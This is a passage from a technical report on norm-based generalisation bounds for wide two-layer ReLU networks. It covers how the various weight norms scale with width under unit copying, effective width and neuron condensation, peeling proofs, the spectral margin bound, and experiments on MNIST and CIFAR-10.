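Copying repeats each row of U k times. For any input x, the vector Ux contains every entry k times, which makes it √k times longer, so the spectral norm of U grows by a factor of √k. The Frobenius norm also grows by a factor of √k, since there are k times as many squared entries. The (2,1) norm is the sum of the row lengths, so it grows by a factor of k.

V has k times as many entries, each 1/k as large. The sum of their squares is therefore k × 1/k² = 1/k of what it was, so the Frobenius norm shrinks by a factor of √k. The spectral norm of V shrinks by the same factor, because it is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of VVᵀ, and every entry of VVᵀ is 1/k of what it was.

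The changes in U and V therefore cancel in the product of the Frobenius norms and in the product of the spectral norms. They also cancel in the path norm, because every original unit now has k copies that each contribute 1/k as much. They do not cancel in the main term of the spectral-norm margin bound of Bartlett and colleagues. That term multiplies the (2,1) norm of U by the spectral norm of V, so it grows by a factor of k/√k = √k. An earlier bound, which Neyshabur and colleagues include in their 2018 comparison, uses the PAC-Bayes method, which averages over randomly perturbed weights. Its main term is √h times the Frobenius norm of U times the spectral norm of V. The changes in the two norms cancel, but √h becomes √(kh), so this term also grows by a factor of √k.

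Both bounds measure how far U is from a reference matrix fixed before training. Here that matrix is zero, but copying a nonzero reference matrix along with U would give the same growth factors.

The table applies these rules to the six-weight network from the first section, where U has the rows (3, 4) and (0, 5) and V = (1, −2). With k = 4, the wide network's U has four copies of each row, and its V has four entries of 0.25 and four of −0.5. The numbers were calculated for this report from the definitions.

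| Quantity | Growth factor | h = 2 | h = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | k | 6 | 24 |
| Frobenius norm of U × Frobenius norm of V | 1 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Spectral norm of U × spectral norm of V | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Path norm | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| (2,1) norm of U × spectral norm of V | √k | 22.4 | 44.7 |
| √h × Frobenius norm of U × spectral norm of V | √k | 22.4 | 44.7 |

(The last two rows are equal because both rows of U have length 5.)

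These quantities appear in the second term of a bound without a further square root, whereas a VC bound contains the square root of the number of weights. All three therefore grow by a factor of √k. Copying the units of a network with h = 128 until it has 32,768 would multiply each by 16, ignoring logarithms. The full formula of Bartlett and colleagues grows a little more slowly at first because it also contains a term for V, which copying does not change. In the example it rises from 52.5 to 80.7.

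Copies do not have to share the outgoing weight equally. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) shows that any split that adds up to the original weight preserves the function. If the first copy of each unit keeps the whole outgoing weight and the other three get zero, the path norm is still 15, but V no longer shrinks, so the Frobenius product doubles to 31.6. Splits with negative parts increase the path norm as well. For example, if two copies get 11 times and −10 times the original weight, that unit's contribution to the path norm is 21 times as large. None of the measures in the table is constant under every change that preserves the function, although the path norm is constant under more of them than the Frobenius product is.

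### Why passing the test is not enough

A bound that increases under equal copying can be arbitrarily large for the same function, so it depends on width, though it might stay constant across some family of trained networks. A bound that does not increase under equal copying can still grow in practice, because training a wider network from scratch does not produce copies of a narrower one.

The product of the Frobenius norms of U and V stays the same when each hidden unit is replaced by k copies that share its outgoing weight equally, because the norm of U grows by √k and that of V shrinks by √k. In the CIFAR-10 networks that Neyshabur and colleagues trained in 2018, the norm of U eventually grew with width but that of V decreased only slightly, so the product increased. The incoming weights of their widest networks also pointed in almost the same directions as at initialisation. Random directions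 in 3,072 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so few of these units can have been copies.

Fukumizu and colleagues give a reason to expect this from optimisation. If a narrow network is at a minimum of the training loss and the loss there is above zero, then under mild conditions copying one of its units turns the minimum into a saddle point, where making the copies different can lower the loss. If the loss is already zero, the copied network is also at a global minimum.

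How wide networks relate to narrow ones also matters to researchers who train one network to predict properties of another, such as test accuracy, from its weights. In *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026) designed such predictors to give the same answer before and after copying. They consider it unclear in advance whether independently trained wide networks are even approximately widened versions of narrow ones. To compare widths, they multiply each layer's spectral norm by the square root of the ratio of its inputs to its outputs, which makes the norm constant under copying. With the standard parametrisation, this normalised norm is already proportional to √h at initialisation.

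With μP, the trained units of a network with one hidden layer behave like independent draws from a distribution that is the same at every width. Their typical size therefore doesn't change with width, and the norms in the table should scale roughly as they do under copying. The predictors that Ma and colleagues trained on small μP networks remained accurate on networks up to 42 times wider, but their accuracy dropped with the standard parametrisation. The copying calculation is therefore a reasonable guide to wide μP networks but a poor one to the networks in most published comparisons of bounds.

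### How many different units a trained network has

Two ReLU units whose incoming weights point in the same direction act as a single unit, as *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) explains. Their weights can have different lengths, since rescaling the outgoing weights makes up for the difference. The number of units left after merging is the effective width. If the effective width stopped growing as h increased, one could merge the units and calculate a bound for the smaller network.

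Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, proved a limit on the effective width of two-layer networks in the mean-field parametrisation. They consider regression with weight decay and SGD with added random noise, let the width go to infinity, and then let the noise go to zero. The incoming weights (including each unit's threshold) end up pointing in at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups, counting the case where all the inputs are on one side. Three points in a triangle have four such divisions, so the network has at most seven different units, however wide it is.

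The limit comes from the patterns of training points on which a unit can be active. There are 2P patterns, two for each division, because either side can be the active one. Among units with the same pattern, a unit's effect on the training outputs is linear in its incoming weights. The training errors therefore push these units' incoming weights towards the same direction, and weight decay shrinks any component that points elsewhere. The training errors have no effect on a unit that is inactive on every training point, so excluding that pattern leaves 2P − 1.

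Liang and colleagues also trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on nine points in the plane for two million steps, using weight decay but no added noise. The theorem allows up to 73 directions for nine points. The weights collapsed into a few clusters, each less than 0.05 degrees wide.

The theorem does not lead to a useful generalisation bound, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. P does not depend on h, but it grows with n. For 100 points in the plane the limit is 9,901 units, far more than the number of examples, and for 50,000 points with 3,072 inputs, as in CIFAR-10, it has about 5,000 digits. Liang and colleagues add that a limit on the number of linear pieces is often too weak anyway, because functions with few pieces can still differ greatly. They mention an earlier guarantee based on the number of pieces, but it applies to classification with a single input and assumes a small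 network generated the labels.

They think their other result, a limit on how steep the learned function can be, is a more promising route to a generalisation bound. This limit is also independent of width, and stronger weight decay tightens it. However, guarantees based only on steepness usually become very weak when there are many inputs.

The collapse can also take a long time. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) follows a two-layer ReLU network with 200 hidden units. The training objective reached a minimum at epoch 447, but the sizes of the units levelled off only around epoch 16,000, and their directions kept converging after that. The networks in the 2018 comparison of bounds were trained without weight decay and only until they reached a target loss, so there is little reason to expect that their units merged.

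There is evidence that larger networks contain groups of units that duplicate each other. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues kept a random subset of the units in a trained network's last hidden layer and switched off the rest, without retraining. On CIFAR-10, about 100 of the 512 units were enough to keep training accuracy near 100%. A subset this large could also reconstruct the whole layer's activity with only small errors that behaved like independent noise. Doimo and colleagues call such subsets clones. According to *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), the number of clones in a layer is roughly its width divided by the smallest clone size, so this layer had about five.

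Clones could explain why test error falls with width, which exact copying cannot do. A wider network averages over more clones, so the noise partly cancels. In these networks, the gap between test error and its floor shrank in proportion to 1/√width, as this explanation predicts. But clones appeared only in networks trained with weight decay to zero training error. They did not appear on ImageNet, where even a network with 8,192 units in its last hidden layer misclassified about 8% of the training images.

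The number of "effective" units also depends on the definition. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, sum the lengths of the units' outgoing weight vectors, square the total and divide by the sum of the squared lengths. This measures how evenly a layer uses its units. It counts copies separately, so fourfold copying raises it from 1.8 to 7.2 for the six-weight network.

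Sager and colleagues trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 31. With ordinary training, the effective count was about 154 at width 256 and 332 at width 2,048. Rescaling the gradients so that every unit received a signal of the same size raised these counts to 254 and 2,046. The networks learned the same algorithm with both methods, and at width 256 test accuracy was 99.8% with ordinary training and 97.6% with rescaling. The number of units in use therefore depends heavily on the training method, even when the learned algorithm is the same and test accuracy is similar.

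Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, counted two kinds of dispensable unit in image classifiers up to 16 times as wide as the smallest: units whose removal barely changes the network's answers, and units whose activity is a linear combination of the others'. In most of their experiments, doubling the width more than doubled the number of dispensable units of at least one kind. The number of remaining units, which is one measure of effective width, also kept growing, but more slowly. Dispensable units also increased with width in networks trained on random labels, whose test accuracy is no better than guessing.

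## Bounds built from products of layer norms

Theorists proposed measuring weights instead of counting them long before networks were large enough to fit random labels. In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1988) gave guarantees that require the number of training examples to grow at least as fast as the number of weights. In *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, Bartlett (1998) proved that a network with small weights can generalise from far fewer examples, because the size of the weights matters more than their number.

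Bartlett studied networks of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, and limited the sum of the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights to at most A. The conference version, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important ...*, measures capacity with the fat-shattering dimension. This is the largest number of points for which functions in the class can produce every combination of outputs at least γ above or below chosen reference values. For two-layer networks with d inputs between −1 and 1, this dimension is at most about A⁶ ln d/γ⁴, up to constants and smaller logarithms. The bound does not depend on the width h, although the VC dimension of the same class is infinite when the number of hidden units is unlimited.

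The bound does not depend on width because a sum over a few hidden units can approximate the sum over all of them. Suppose each hidden unit's output lies between −1 and 1 and the absolute outgoing weights add up to A. Then some combination of k units, each with an outgoing weight of A/k or −A/k, reproduces the network's outputs with a mean squared error of at most about A²/k. For A = 10, 400 units give a root-mean-square error of at most about 0.5, whether the original network had a thousand units or a million.

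*Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) gives a shorter argument. If the absolute outgoing weights add up to 1, the network's match with random signs is a weighted average of its units' matches, some with their signs flipped. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so by this measure the network is no more complex than a single hidden unit.

But A can itself depend on the width. Output weights usually start at a size of about 1/√h, so the absolute values of h weights sum to about √h, which is 11 at h = 128 and 181 at h = 32,768.

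### Which norms remove the width

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, worked out which other norms have this property. They take the p-norm of each unit's incoming weights, then the q-norm of the results across a layer, and multiply the layers together. (The p-norm adds up the p-th powers of the absolute values and takes the p-th root. With p = ∞ it is the largest absolute value.) Their bound on the Rademacher complexity multiplies this product by

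2h^max(0, 1 − 1/p − 1/q)

for every layer after the first.

The exponent is zero for the Frobenius norm (p = q = 2) and for Bartlett's constraint (p = 1, q = ∞). Limiting only the length of each unit's incoming weight vector (p = 2, q = ∞) gives an exponent of 1/2, so each layer constrained this way multiplies the bound by √h.

In networks with at least three layers, no proof can remove the width factor. Neyshabur and colleagues show this by copying a unit h times and averaging the copies, which leaves the function unchanged but reduces the norm product. With enough copies, a network can fit any labels on any number of points with an arbitrarily small norm product, so limiting the product without limiting the width cannot guarantee generalisation.

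The same paper connects the Frobenius norm to the path norm. If a hidden ReLU unit has an incoming weight vector of length a and an outgoing weight of size b, rescaling the unit without changing the network's function can change a and b but not ab. Since a² + b² is at least 2ab, with equality when a = b, the smallest sum of squared weights among two-layer networks that compute a given function is twice the smallest path norm. Weight decay penalises squared weights, so it in effect penalises the path norm.

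The path norm is at most the product of the two Frobenius norms for any choice of weights. In the six-weight network, the path norm is 15 and the product is 15.8.

### Peeling off one layer at a time

The proof for Frobenius norms removes the layers one by one, a technique called peeling. In the two-layer case, the network has one output and weights U and V, with Frobenius norms at most R and S respectively. Each training input has length at most r and gets a random sign. The proof bounds how well the best such network can match these signs.

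1. **Remove V.** Fix U, multiply each input's hidden-layer output by its sign, and add up the results to get one vector with h entries. The best V points in the direction of this vector, so the match is S times the vector's length, divided by n.
2. **Reduce the h units to one.** The squared length of the vector is a sum over hidden units. Each unit contributes the squared length of its incoming weights times a factor that depends only on their direction. The squared lengths can add up to at most R², so the best network gives all of R² to the unit with the best direction and nothing to the rest.
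3. **Remove the ReLU.** The ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, and applying such a function does not help a class match random signs. This step costs a factor of 2, because the remaining unit's match may be positive or negative.
4. **Bound the linear function that remains.** Its weight vector has length R, so its complexity is at most Rr/√n, as in the linear example from the first section.

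The complexity of the network is then at most 2RSr/√n, and with a margin loss the capacity is proportional to (RSr/γ)².

Width disappears in step 2 because the bound covers a network that concentrates its entire weight budget in one unit, even if the trained network spreads the same budget over thousands of units that each contribute very little.

Deeper networks need steps 2 and 3 once per hidden layer, so the factor becomes 2^(L−1), or 512 for ten layers. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, reduced this by peeling inside an exponential function and taking the logarithm at the end. This puts the factors of 2 inside the logarithm, so the total becomes √(2L ln 2) + 1, about 4.7 for ten layers. They also proved a version without any L, but it improves more slowly with n. Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of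 ReLU Networks*, later removed the depth factor in most cases without slowing the improvement with n.

Golowich and colleagues point out that their "size-independent" bound is independent of the network's size only if the product of the layer norms stays below a constant, a condition they call "quite restrictive in practice". If each of the L layers has a Frobenius norm of 2, for example, the product is 2^L.

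A theorist can impose such a limit. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), for example, uses norm constraints to remove the width from a statistical bound for regression, and builds wide networks that satisfy the constraints. Ordinary training doesn't constrain the norms, so the theorem has to cover whatever norms training produces. The standard solution is to prove the bound for a series of limits, each twice the last, and then use the bound for the smallest limit that the trained network satisfies. The bound therefore grows with the network's actual norms.

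### The norm of the starting weights

Those norms are large before training begins. A common initialisation rule for ReLU layers draws each entry of U0 from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/d. Each row has d entries, so its squared length is about 2. U0 has h rows, so its Frobenius norm is about √(2h).

The spectral norm grows more slowly, and for a large random matrix of this kind it is about √2 × (1 + √(h/d)). If the output layer follows the same rule, the entries of V0 have variance 2/h, and its Frobenius norm is about √(2c) at every width. The table gives the resulting values for CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072 and c = 10.

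| Quantity at the random start | Formula | h = 128 | h = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm of U0 | √(2h) | 16 | 256 |
| Spectral norm of U0 | √2 (1 + √(h/d)) | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| Frobenius norm of V0 | √(2c) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Product of the Frobenius norms | 2√(ch) | 72 | 1,145 |
| Path norm | about 2√(ch) | 72 | 1,145 |

The capacity contains the square of the Frobenius product, which is 4ch and so is proportional to the width, like the number of weights. From 128 to 32,768 units, the second term of the bound grows by a factor of 16, the same as the VC bound without its logarithm. Replacing the weight count with a norm therefore doesn't change the trend, at least for a network that stays near its starting point.

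The function computed at initialisation does not grow in this way. Each score is a sum of h terms with random signs, and the size of each term shrinks in proportion to 1/√h. The terms mostly cancel, so the typical size of a score is the same at every width. The norms add up sizes regardless of sign, so this cancellation does not reduce them.

Training adds little to the Frobenius norm of U in a wide network. Suppose it moves U by a Frobenius distance of 10, perpendicular to the initial matrix U0. At width h = 128, the norm rises from 16 to 18.9, and the movement accounts for 28% of the squared norm. At h = 32,768, the norm rises from 256 to 256.2, and the movement accounts for 0.15%. In the CIFAR-10 networks that Neyshabur and colleagues trained in 2018, the distance from initialisation fell as the networks got wider, so they attributed the norm's growth with width to the random initialisation.

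Lei and Xie measured norms from the starting weights, which were drawn by a rule of this kind, and found the resulting path norm almost insensitive to width on MNIST. But the peeling proof does not work for norms measured this way. Step 2 splits each unit's contribution into a length and a direction, which is possible for the weights themselves but not for their change from a fixed starting point.

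Another remedy would be to use the spectral norm, which grows only 3.5-fold in the table. But the spectral bound that Neyshabur and colleagues listed in 2017 has h as an explicit factor in its capacity, and they did not know whether the factor was necessary. In the second term of that bound, the product of √h and the spectral norm of U grows 57-fold at random initialisation.

Golowich and colleagues proved that some factor of this kind is unavoidable if one limits only the spectral norms, since the complexity can then be as large as √h times their product. Their construction for deeper networks uses an unusual activation function, but Neyshabur and colleagues proved the same in 2018 for two-layer ReLU networks with as many hidden units as inputs. This happens because a matrix can stretch many directions by the maximum amount at once. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix with spectral norm 1 can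 have a Frobenius norm of 10.

### Measurements on MNIST

Neyshabur and colleagues (2017) tested whether any of these quantities follows the test error of real networks. They trained two-layer ReLU networks of different widths on MNIST, repeating their experiment from 2014. They used SGD with a batch size of 64, a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9, and no weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation. If a network could reach zero training error, they continued training until its cross-entropy loss fell below 0.0001.

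The norms depend on when training stops. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can reduce the cross-entropy further by scaling up its outputs, so the weights keep growing as long as training continues. Dividing by the margin corrects for this. The smallest margin depends heavily on a few unusual images, so the researchers used the margin that 5% of the training images fall below.

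As in 2014, test error kept falling beyond the 32 units needed to fit the training data. All the norm-based measures fell with it up to 128 units, but not beyond:

| Measure, divided by the margin | Beyond 128 units |
|---|---|
| Product of Frobenius norms (ℓ2 norm) | Rises |
| ℓ1 path norm: sum of absolute weight products over all routes from input to output | Rises |
| ℓ2 path norm: root of the sum of squared weight products over all routes | Follows test error, but only without the factors of h that its bound requires |
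| Spectral norm | Rises beyond 512 units, even without the factor of h |
| Sharpness and norm together | Stops explaining the fall in test error |

The ℓ2 path norm looks successful only because the plots leave out terms that depend on the number of hidden units, h. Its capacity contains h as a factor, which Neyshabur and colleagues say is unavoidable. At the random start, the ℓ2 path norm is about 2√c, or 6.3, at every width. Multiplying it by √h gives 72 at h = 128 and 1,145 at h = 32,768, the same values as for the ordinary path norm.

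The random initial weights may also explain how the spectral norm changes with width. For full-size MNIST images (d = 784 pixels), the formula gives 2.0 at 128 units, 2.6 at 512 and 4.6 at 4,096. A learned component that shrinks with width could hide this increase in narrow networks but not in wide ones. The fall in all the measures up to 128 units probably has a different cause. A network that can only just fit its data needs large weights for the margins it achieves, as in the simplified models that Belkin and colleagues used to explain double descent.

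Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the weights are disturbed. Neyshabur and colleagues added random noise to every weight, with a scale proportional to 10 times the weight's size plus 1, and averaged the rise over 1,000 draws. The bound they used adds this rise to a term that compares the size of the weights with that of the noise. More noise reduces the second term but increases the sharpness, so they plotted the two against each other for many noise levels. The curves moved down as the networks grew to 128 units, as an explanation of test error would require, but they did not account for the lower test error of wider networks.

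The same measures did better in the paper's other experiments. The researchers trained a VGG-type convolutional network on subsets of CIFAR-10, and every norm was higher for random labels than for true ones. The difference grew with the size of the training set. They also trained the network on 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. The network fitted every image, but its test error and the norms both rose with the number of random labels.

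In those experiments the architecture stays the same, so the starting weights contribute about the same amount to every network's norms and the differences come from training. That contribution changes with width, and in wide networks it is larger than the contribution from training. The norms can therefore be a reasonable guide to what a given network has learned but useless for comparing networks of different widths.

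Newer bounds reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* combines norms with the approximate rank of the weight matrices, which can be much lower than the width. In its experiments, the bounds grow in proportion to the width from 100 to 300 units, as a parameter-counting bound for those networks does. They stay roughly level from 300 to 700 units, where the test error is also level, and begin to grow again between 800 and 1,000.

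## The spectral-norm margin bound

The product of Frobenius norms grows with width mainly because it includes the random initial weights. The margin bound that Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2017 can leave these weights out of one of its factors. That factor measures the distance of each weight matrix from a reference matrix, and the initial weights are a natural choice of reference.

For a two-layer ReLU network with references U0 and V0, write ‖·‖σ for the spectral norm and ‖·‖₂,₁ for the (2,1) norm. The complexity of the network is

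R = [(‖V‖σ ‖U − U0‖₂,₁)^(2/3) + (‖U‖σ ‖V − V0‖₂,₁)^(2/3)]^(3/2).

If r is the largest length of a training input, then with high probability every network and every threshold γ satisfy

test error ≤ share of training points with margin at most γ + (rR / γ√n) × logarithms,

plus the usual small term for an unlucky training set. With L layers, R is the product of all the spectral norms times a sum of the same kind over the layers.

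For the six-weight network, R is 52.5 if both references are zero. If instead U0 has the rows (3, 3) and (0, 4), each row of U has moved by 1, so ‖U − U0‖₂,₁ is 2. If V has not moved, R then falls to 2.24 × 2 ≈ 4.5.

The product of the spectral norms is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify the difference between two inputs. To test this quantity, Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The Lipschitz constant closely tracked the gap between test and training error. It kept growing during training after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth. Margins divided by R were much smaller for random labels than for true ones, and by this measure CIFAR-100 looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Weight decay made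 no visible difference.

These experiments changed the data and the training time but kept the architecture fixed, so they did not test how the bound changes with width.

### Where the proof adds up the units

The proof replaces the class of networks with a finite list, called a cover. For every network in the class, some entry on the list has outputs within ε of the network's outputs, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all training points. If the list is short, the class behaves almost like a small finite class.

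The training inputs form a table with one row per example and one column per input coordinate (for images, one per pixel and colour). The signals that reach the hidden units form a second table, with one row per example and one column per unit. This second table is a sum of pieces, one for each weight in U. Each piece is the input column that the weight multiplies, scaled by the weight and placed in the column of the unit that the weight feeds.

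The cover approximates the sum with k pieces, all rescaled to the same size and repeated where necessary. If the sizes of the original pieces add up to S, some choice of k pieces has a squared error of at most S²/k, so about k = S²/ε² pieces are enough for an error of ε. Bartlett's 1998 proof used the same idea to approximate thousands of hidden units with a few hundred. There are 2dh possible pieces, counting both signs, so the cover has at most (2dh)^k elements, and the logarithm of its size is at most k ln(2dh). So far, the width h appears only inside a logarithm.

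The (2,1) norm enters through S. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sizes of a single unit's pieces add up to at most the length of its weight vector times the size of the data table. Summing over units shows that S is at most the (2,1) norm of U times the size of the data table. Using the Frobenius norm instead introduces a factor of h into the logarithm of the list's length, and a factor of √h into the final bound.

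The reference matrix U0 does not make the list longer at this stage, because it is fixed and can be added to every entry. The list therefore only has to cover U − U0.

The output layer needs its own list. An error in the hidden layer passes through the ReLU, which cannot increase it, and then through V, which magnifies it by at most ‖V‖σ. The inputs to V may in turn be ‖U‖σ times as large as the original data. The logarithm of the combined list is therefore proportional to

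(‖V‖σ ‖U − U0‖₂,₁)²/ε₁² + (‖U‖σ ‖V − V0‖₂,₁)²/ε₂²,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the shares of the total error ε that come from the two layers. Choosing the best split of ε produces the powers 2/3 and 3/2 in R. The spectral norms are those of the complete matrices, starting weights included, because the complete matrices determine how much errors and data grow.

Dudley's entropy integral, a standard calculation, then combines the covers at all values of ε into a bound on the Rademacher complexity. The slope of the margin loss contributes the factor 1/γ. Bartlett and colleagues use a grid of norm limits, as in the Frobenius case, so that the bound holds for whatever norms training produces.

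The proof also gives explicit constants. For norm limits fixed in advance, the second term of the bound is

72 ln(2W) ln(n) × rR/(γ√n),

where W is the largest layer size, counting the input. For CIFAR-10 and h = 128, the constant, the logarithms and 1/√n together come to about 30. With zero references, rR/γ cannot be much less than 2 if most training points reach the margin γ, because a margin is at most √2 times the input length times the product of the spectral norms. The term is then at least about 60 at any width, so with these constants the theorem can only be useful here as a way of comparing networks.

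### How small movements add up

Suppose training moves U by a Frobenius distance of 10. If only one unit changes, the (2,1) distance is also 10. If all h units move equally far, each moves 10/√h and the (2,1) distance is 10√h. This distance is 113 at h = 128, where each unit moves 0.88, and 1,810 at h = 32,768, where each unit moves 0.055.

The (2,1) distance can therefore grow 16-fold while the Frobenius distance stays the same. As a network gets wider, each unit's movement has to shrink faster than 1/√h for the Frobenius distance to shrink, and faster than 1/h for the (2,1) distance to shrink. The output layer does not have this problem because V has one row per class, so on CIFAR-10 its (2,1) norm is at most √10 times its Frobenius norm at any width.

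The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) rewrites the bound with depth and the square root of width as separate factors, which makes its hidden dependence on them visible.

### Ten widths on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

In their 2018 paper, Neyshabur and colleagues compared the bounds on two-layer networks with 64 to 32,768 hidden units, doubling the width each time. They trained the networks using SGD with a batch size of 64, momentum of 0.9 and a fixed learning rate of 0.001, and stopped when the cross-entropy reached 0.01 or after 1,000 passes through the data.

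They calculated each bound with its constants and logarithms, using the same 5% margin as in 2017. For the bounds that allow a reference matrix, they used the random initial weights. Two older bounds apply only to problems with two classes, so the researchers multiplied Bartlett and Mendelson's by c and the Frobenius bound by √c.

The table lists the main term of each earlier bound and the reason it grows with width.

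| Bound | Main term | Why it grows |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | Number of weights | h is in the formula |
| Bartlett and Mendelson | Largest sum of absolute incoming weights of any unit in U, times the same for V | Each output adds up weights from h units |
| Product of Frobenius norms | Frobenius norm of U × Frobenius norm of V | U contains the random starting weights |
| Bartlett and colleagues | (2,1) distance of U × spectral norm of V | Many units each move a little |
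| PAC-Bayes version of the spectral bound | √h × Frobenius distance of U × spectral norm of V | √h is in the formula |

Test error kept falling as width increased well beyond the 128 units needed to fit the training data, but every earlier norm-based bound fell at first and then rose significantly. In the same paper, Neyshabur and colleagues proposed a new bound that uses the Frobenius distance from initialisation, and only this bound fell across the whole range. It was also lower than the other norm-based bounds at every width, and lower than the VC bound for networks with more than 1,024 units.

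The earlier bounds, like the new one, had capacities far above the number of training examples, so all of them were vacuous.

Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the rise in the bound of Bartlett and colleagues mainly to the (2,1) distance of U. In their networks, each unit's movement shrank faster than 1/√h, so the Frobenius distance fell. The movement did not shrink fast enough to offset the growing number of units, so the (2,1) distance rose. The two distances would be similar only if training changed just a few units, but the hidden layers were dense, meaning that training changed most units by similar amounts.

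This growth cannot come from the initial weights, because they were subtracted. The comparison depends on the stopping rule, since wider networks reached the target loss in fewer passes and so had less time to move away from their initial weights. More training would probably have increased the distances, but the size of the increase at each width cannot be determined from this experiment.

### What spectral norms can guarantee

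A better proof might avoid the (2,1) norm. Bartlett and colleagues used networks that compute linear functions to prove that the complexity of the class must be at least proportional to the product of the spectral norms. The best outcome would be a bound that contains only this product, which they did not rule out.

The 2018 lower bound of Neyshabur and colleagues is larger by a factor of √h. It applies to ReLU networks with one output when h = d ≤ n, and on some dataset it makes the Rademacher complexity at least proportional to

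(sum over hidden units of outgoing weight size × incoming distance) × ‖X‖/n,

where ‖X‖ is the size of the data table. Let every unit have an outgoing weight of ‖V‖σ/√h and an incoming distance of ‖U‖σ. The sum is then √h times the product of the spectral norms. Linear networks with the same spectral norms do not have the extra factor, so the ReLU must be its source.

Replacing a matrix's entries with their absolute values can increase its spectral norm. For example, a 4 × 4 matrix with perpendicular rows and entries of ±1/2 has spectral norm 1. Taking absolute values gives a matrix whose entries are all 1/2, which stretches the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) by a factor of 2. For an h × h matrix with perpendicular rows and entries of ±1/√h, the factor is √h. ReLU units can compute absolute values, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

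Rademacher complexity grows with the size of a network's outputs, while an error rate never exceeds 1, so a high complexity does not always mean that learning needs more examples. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, therefore used the fat-shattering dimension, which gives a lower bound on the number of examples needed for any guarantee that covers all data distributions.

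Their proof builds a network for every possible labelling of m perpendicular inputs of length r:

1. Draw a random sign for every pair of a hidden unit and an input.
2. Set each unit's incoming weights to a combination of the inputs labelled plus, so that the unit receives +δ or −δ on each of those inputs, according to the sign. It receives 0 on the inputs labelled minus.
3. Give all h units the same outgoing weight, ‖V‖σ/√h.

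On an input labelled plus, about half the units receive +δ. The ReLU removes the negative signals of the other units, which would otherwise mostly cancel the positive ones, so the score is about ‖V‖σ δ√h/2. On an input labelled minus, the score is exactly 0.

The random signs keep the spectral norm of U small, at most a constant times δ(√h + √m)/r. If m is at least h, a limit on the spectral norm therefore allows δ to be about r‖U‖σ/√m, and the score is proportional to

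r‖U‖σ‖V‖σ √(h/m).

The score stays above a fixed margin as long as m is at most a constant times (r‖U‖σ‖V‖σ)²h. The number of points that the class can label in every possible way therefore grows in proportion to the width h, and so does the number of examples that a guarantee needs.

A limit on the Frobenius norm stops this construction. If all the inputs have the label plus, the Frobenius norm of U is δ√(hm)/r, so the limit forces δ to shrink by a further factor of √h, which cancels the √h in the score. For ReLU networks, the peeling proof already gives a width-independent guarantee under such a limit. For networks with one output, Vardi and colleagues extended this guarantee to any activation function that is 0 at 0 and magnifies differences by at most a fixed factor.

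The lower bound needs an input dimension at least as large as the number of points, so it does not fully apply to small photographs. When h is larger than d, the Frobenius norm of U is at most √d times its spectral norm. Limiting the spectral norm of U therefore gives a guarantee for CIFAR-10, with an extra factor that stops growing at h = 3,072, where it is about 55. That factor is still too large for the guarantee to be useful, and the spectral norm of U keeps growing with width at random initialisation. Vardi and colleagues do not know how much a fixed input dimension reduces the number of examples needed.

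They found two other exceptions. One is for smooth activation functions, since the construction needs the sharp bend of the ReLU at zero. For polynomials and some S-shaped functions, the spectral norm alone gives a width-independent bound. Smooth approximations of the ReLU also have a width-independent bound, but it grows exponentially with the square of the spectral norm, and faster the more closely they approximate the ReLU.

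The other exception is a convolutional layer that applies one filter to many patches of an image. The layer's spectral norm limits the Euclidean norm of the filter, so the bound does not depend on the number of patches, although it increases with the overlap between them. With max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response, a factor of the logarithm of the number of patches is unavoidable. Both results treat the number of patches as the width, so they do not cover the usual way of widening a convolutional network, which is to add filters.

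For deeper networks, *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a width-independent guarantee that uses the Frobenius norm of only the first layer and the spectral norms of the rest. The guarantee depends exponentially on the spectral norms.

So the Frobenius norm is enough, and the (2,1) norm in the bound of Bartlett and colleagues is stricter than necessary. But Vardi and colleagues measure U from zero, so the norm in their guarantee includes the starting weights. They left the extension to distances from a reference matrix for future work.

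### Using approximate low rank

A bound can also use the structure of the trained matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it does not map to zero, and a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 20 takes about 40,000 numbers to describe instead of a million. Training often produces matrices that are close to low rank, especially in deep networks with weight decay.

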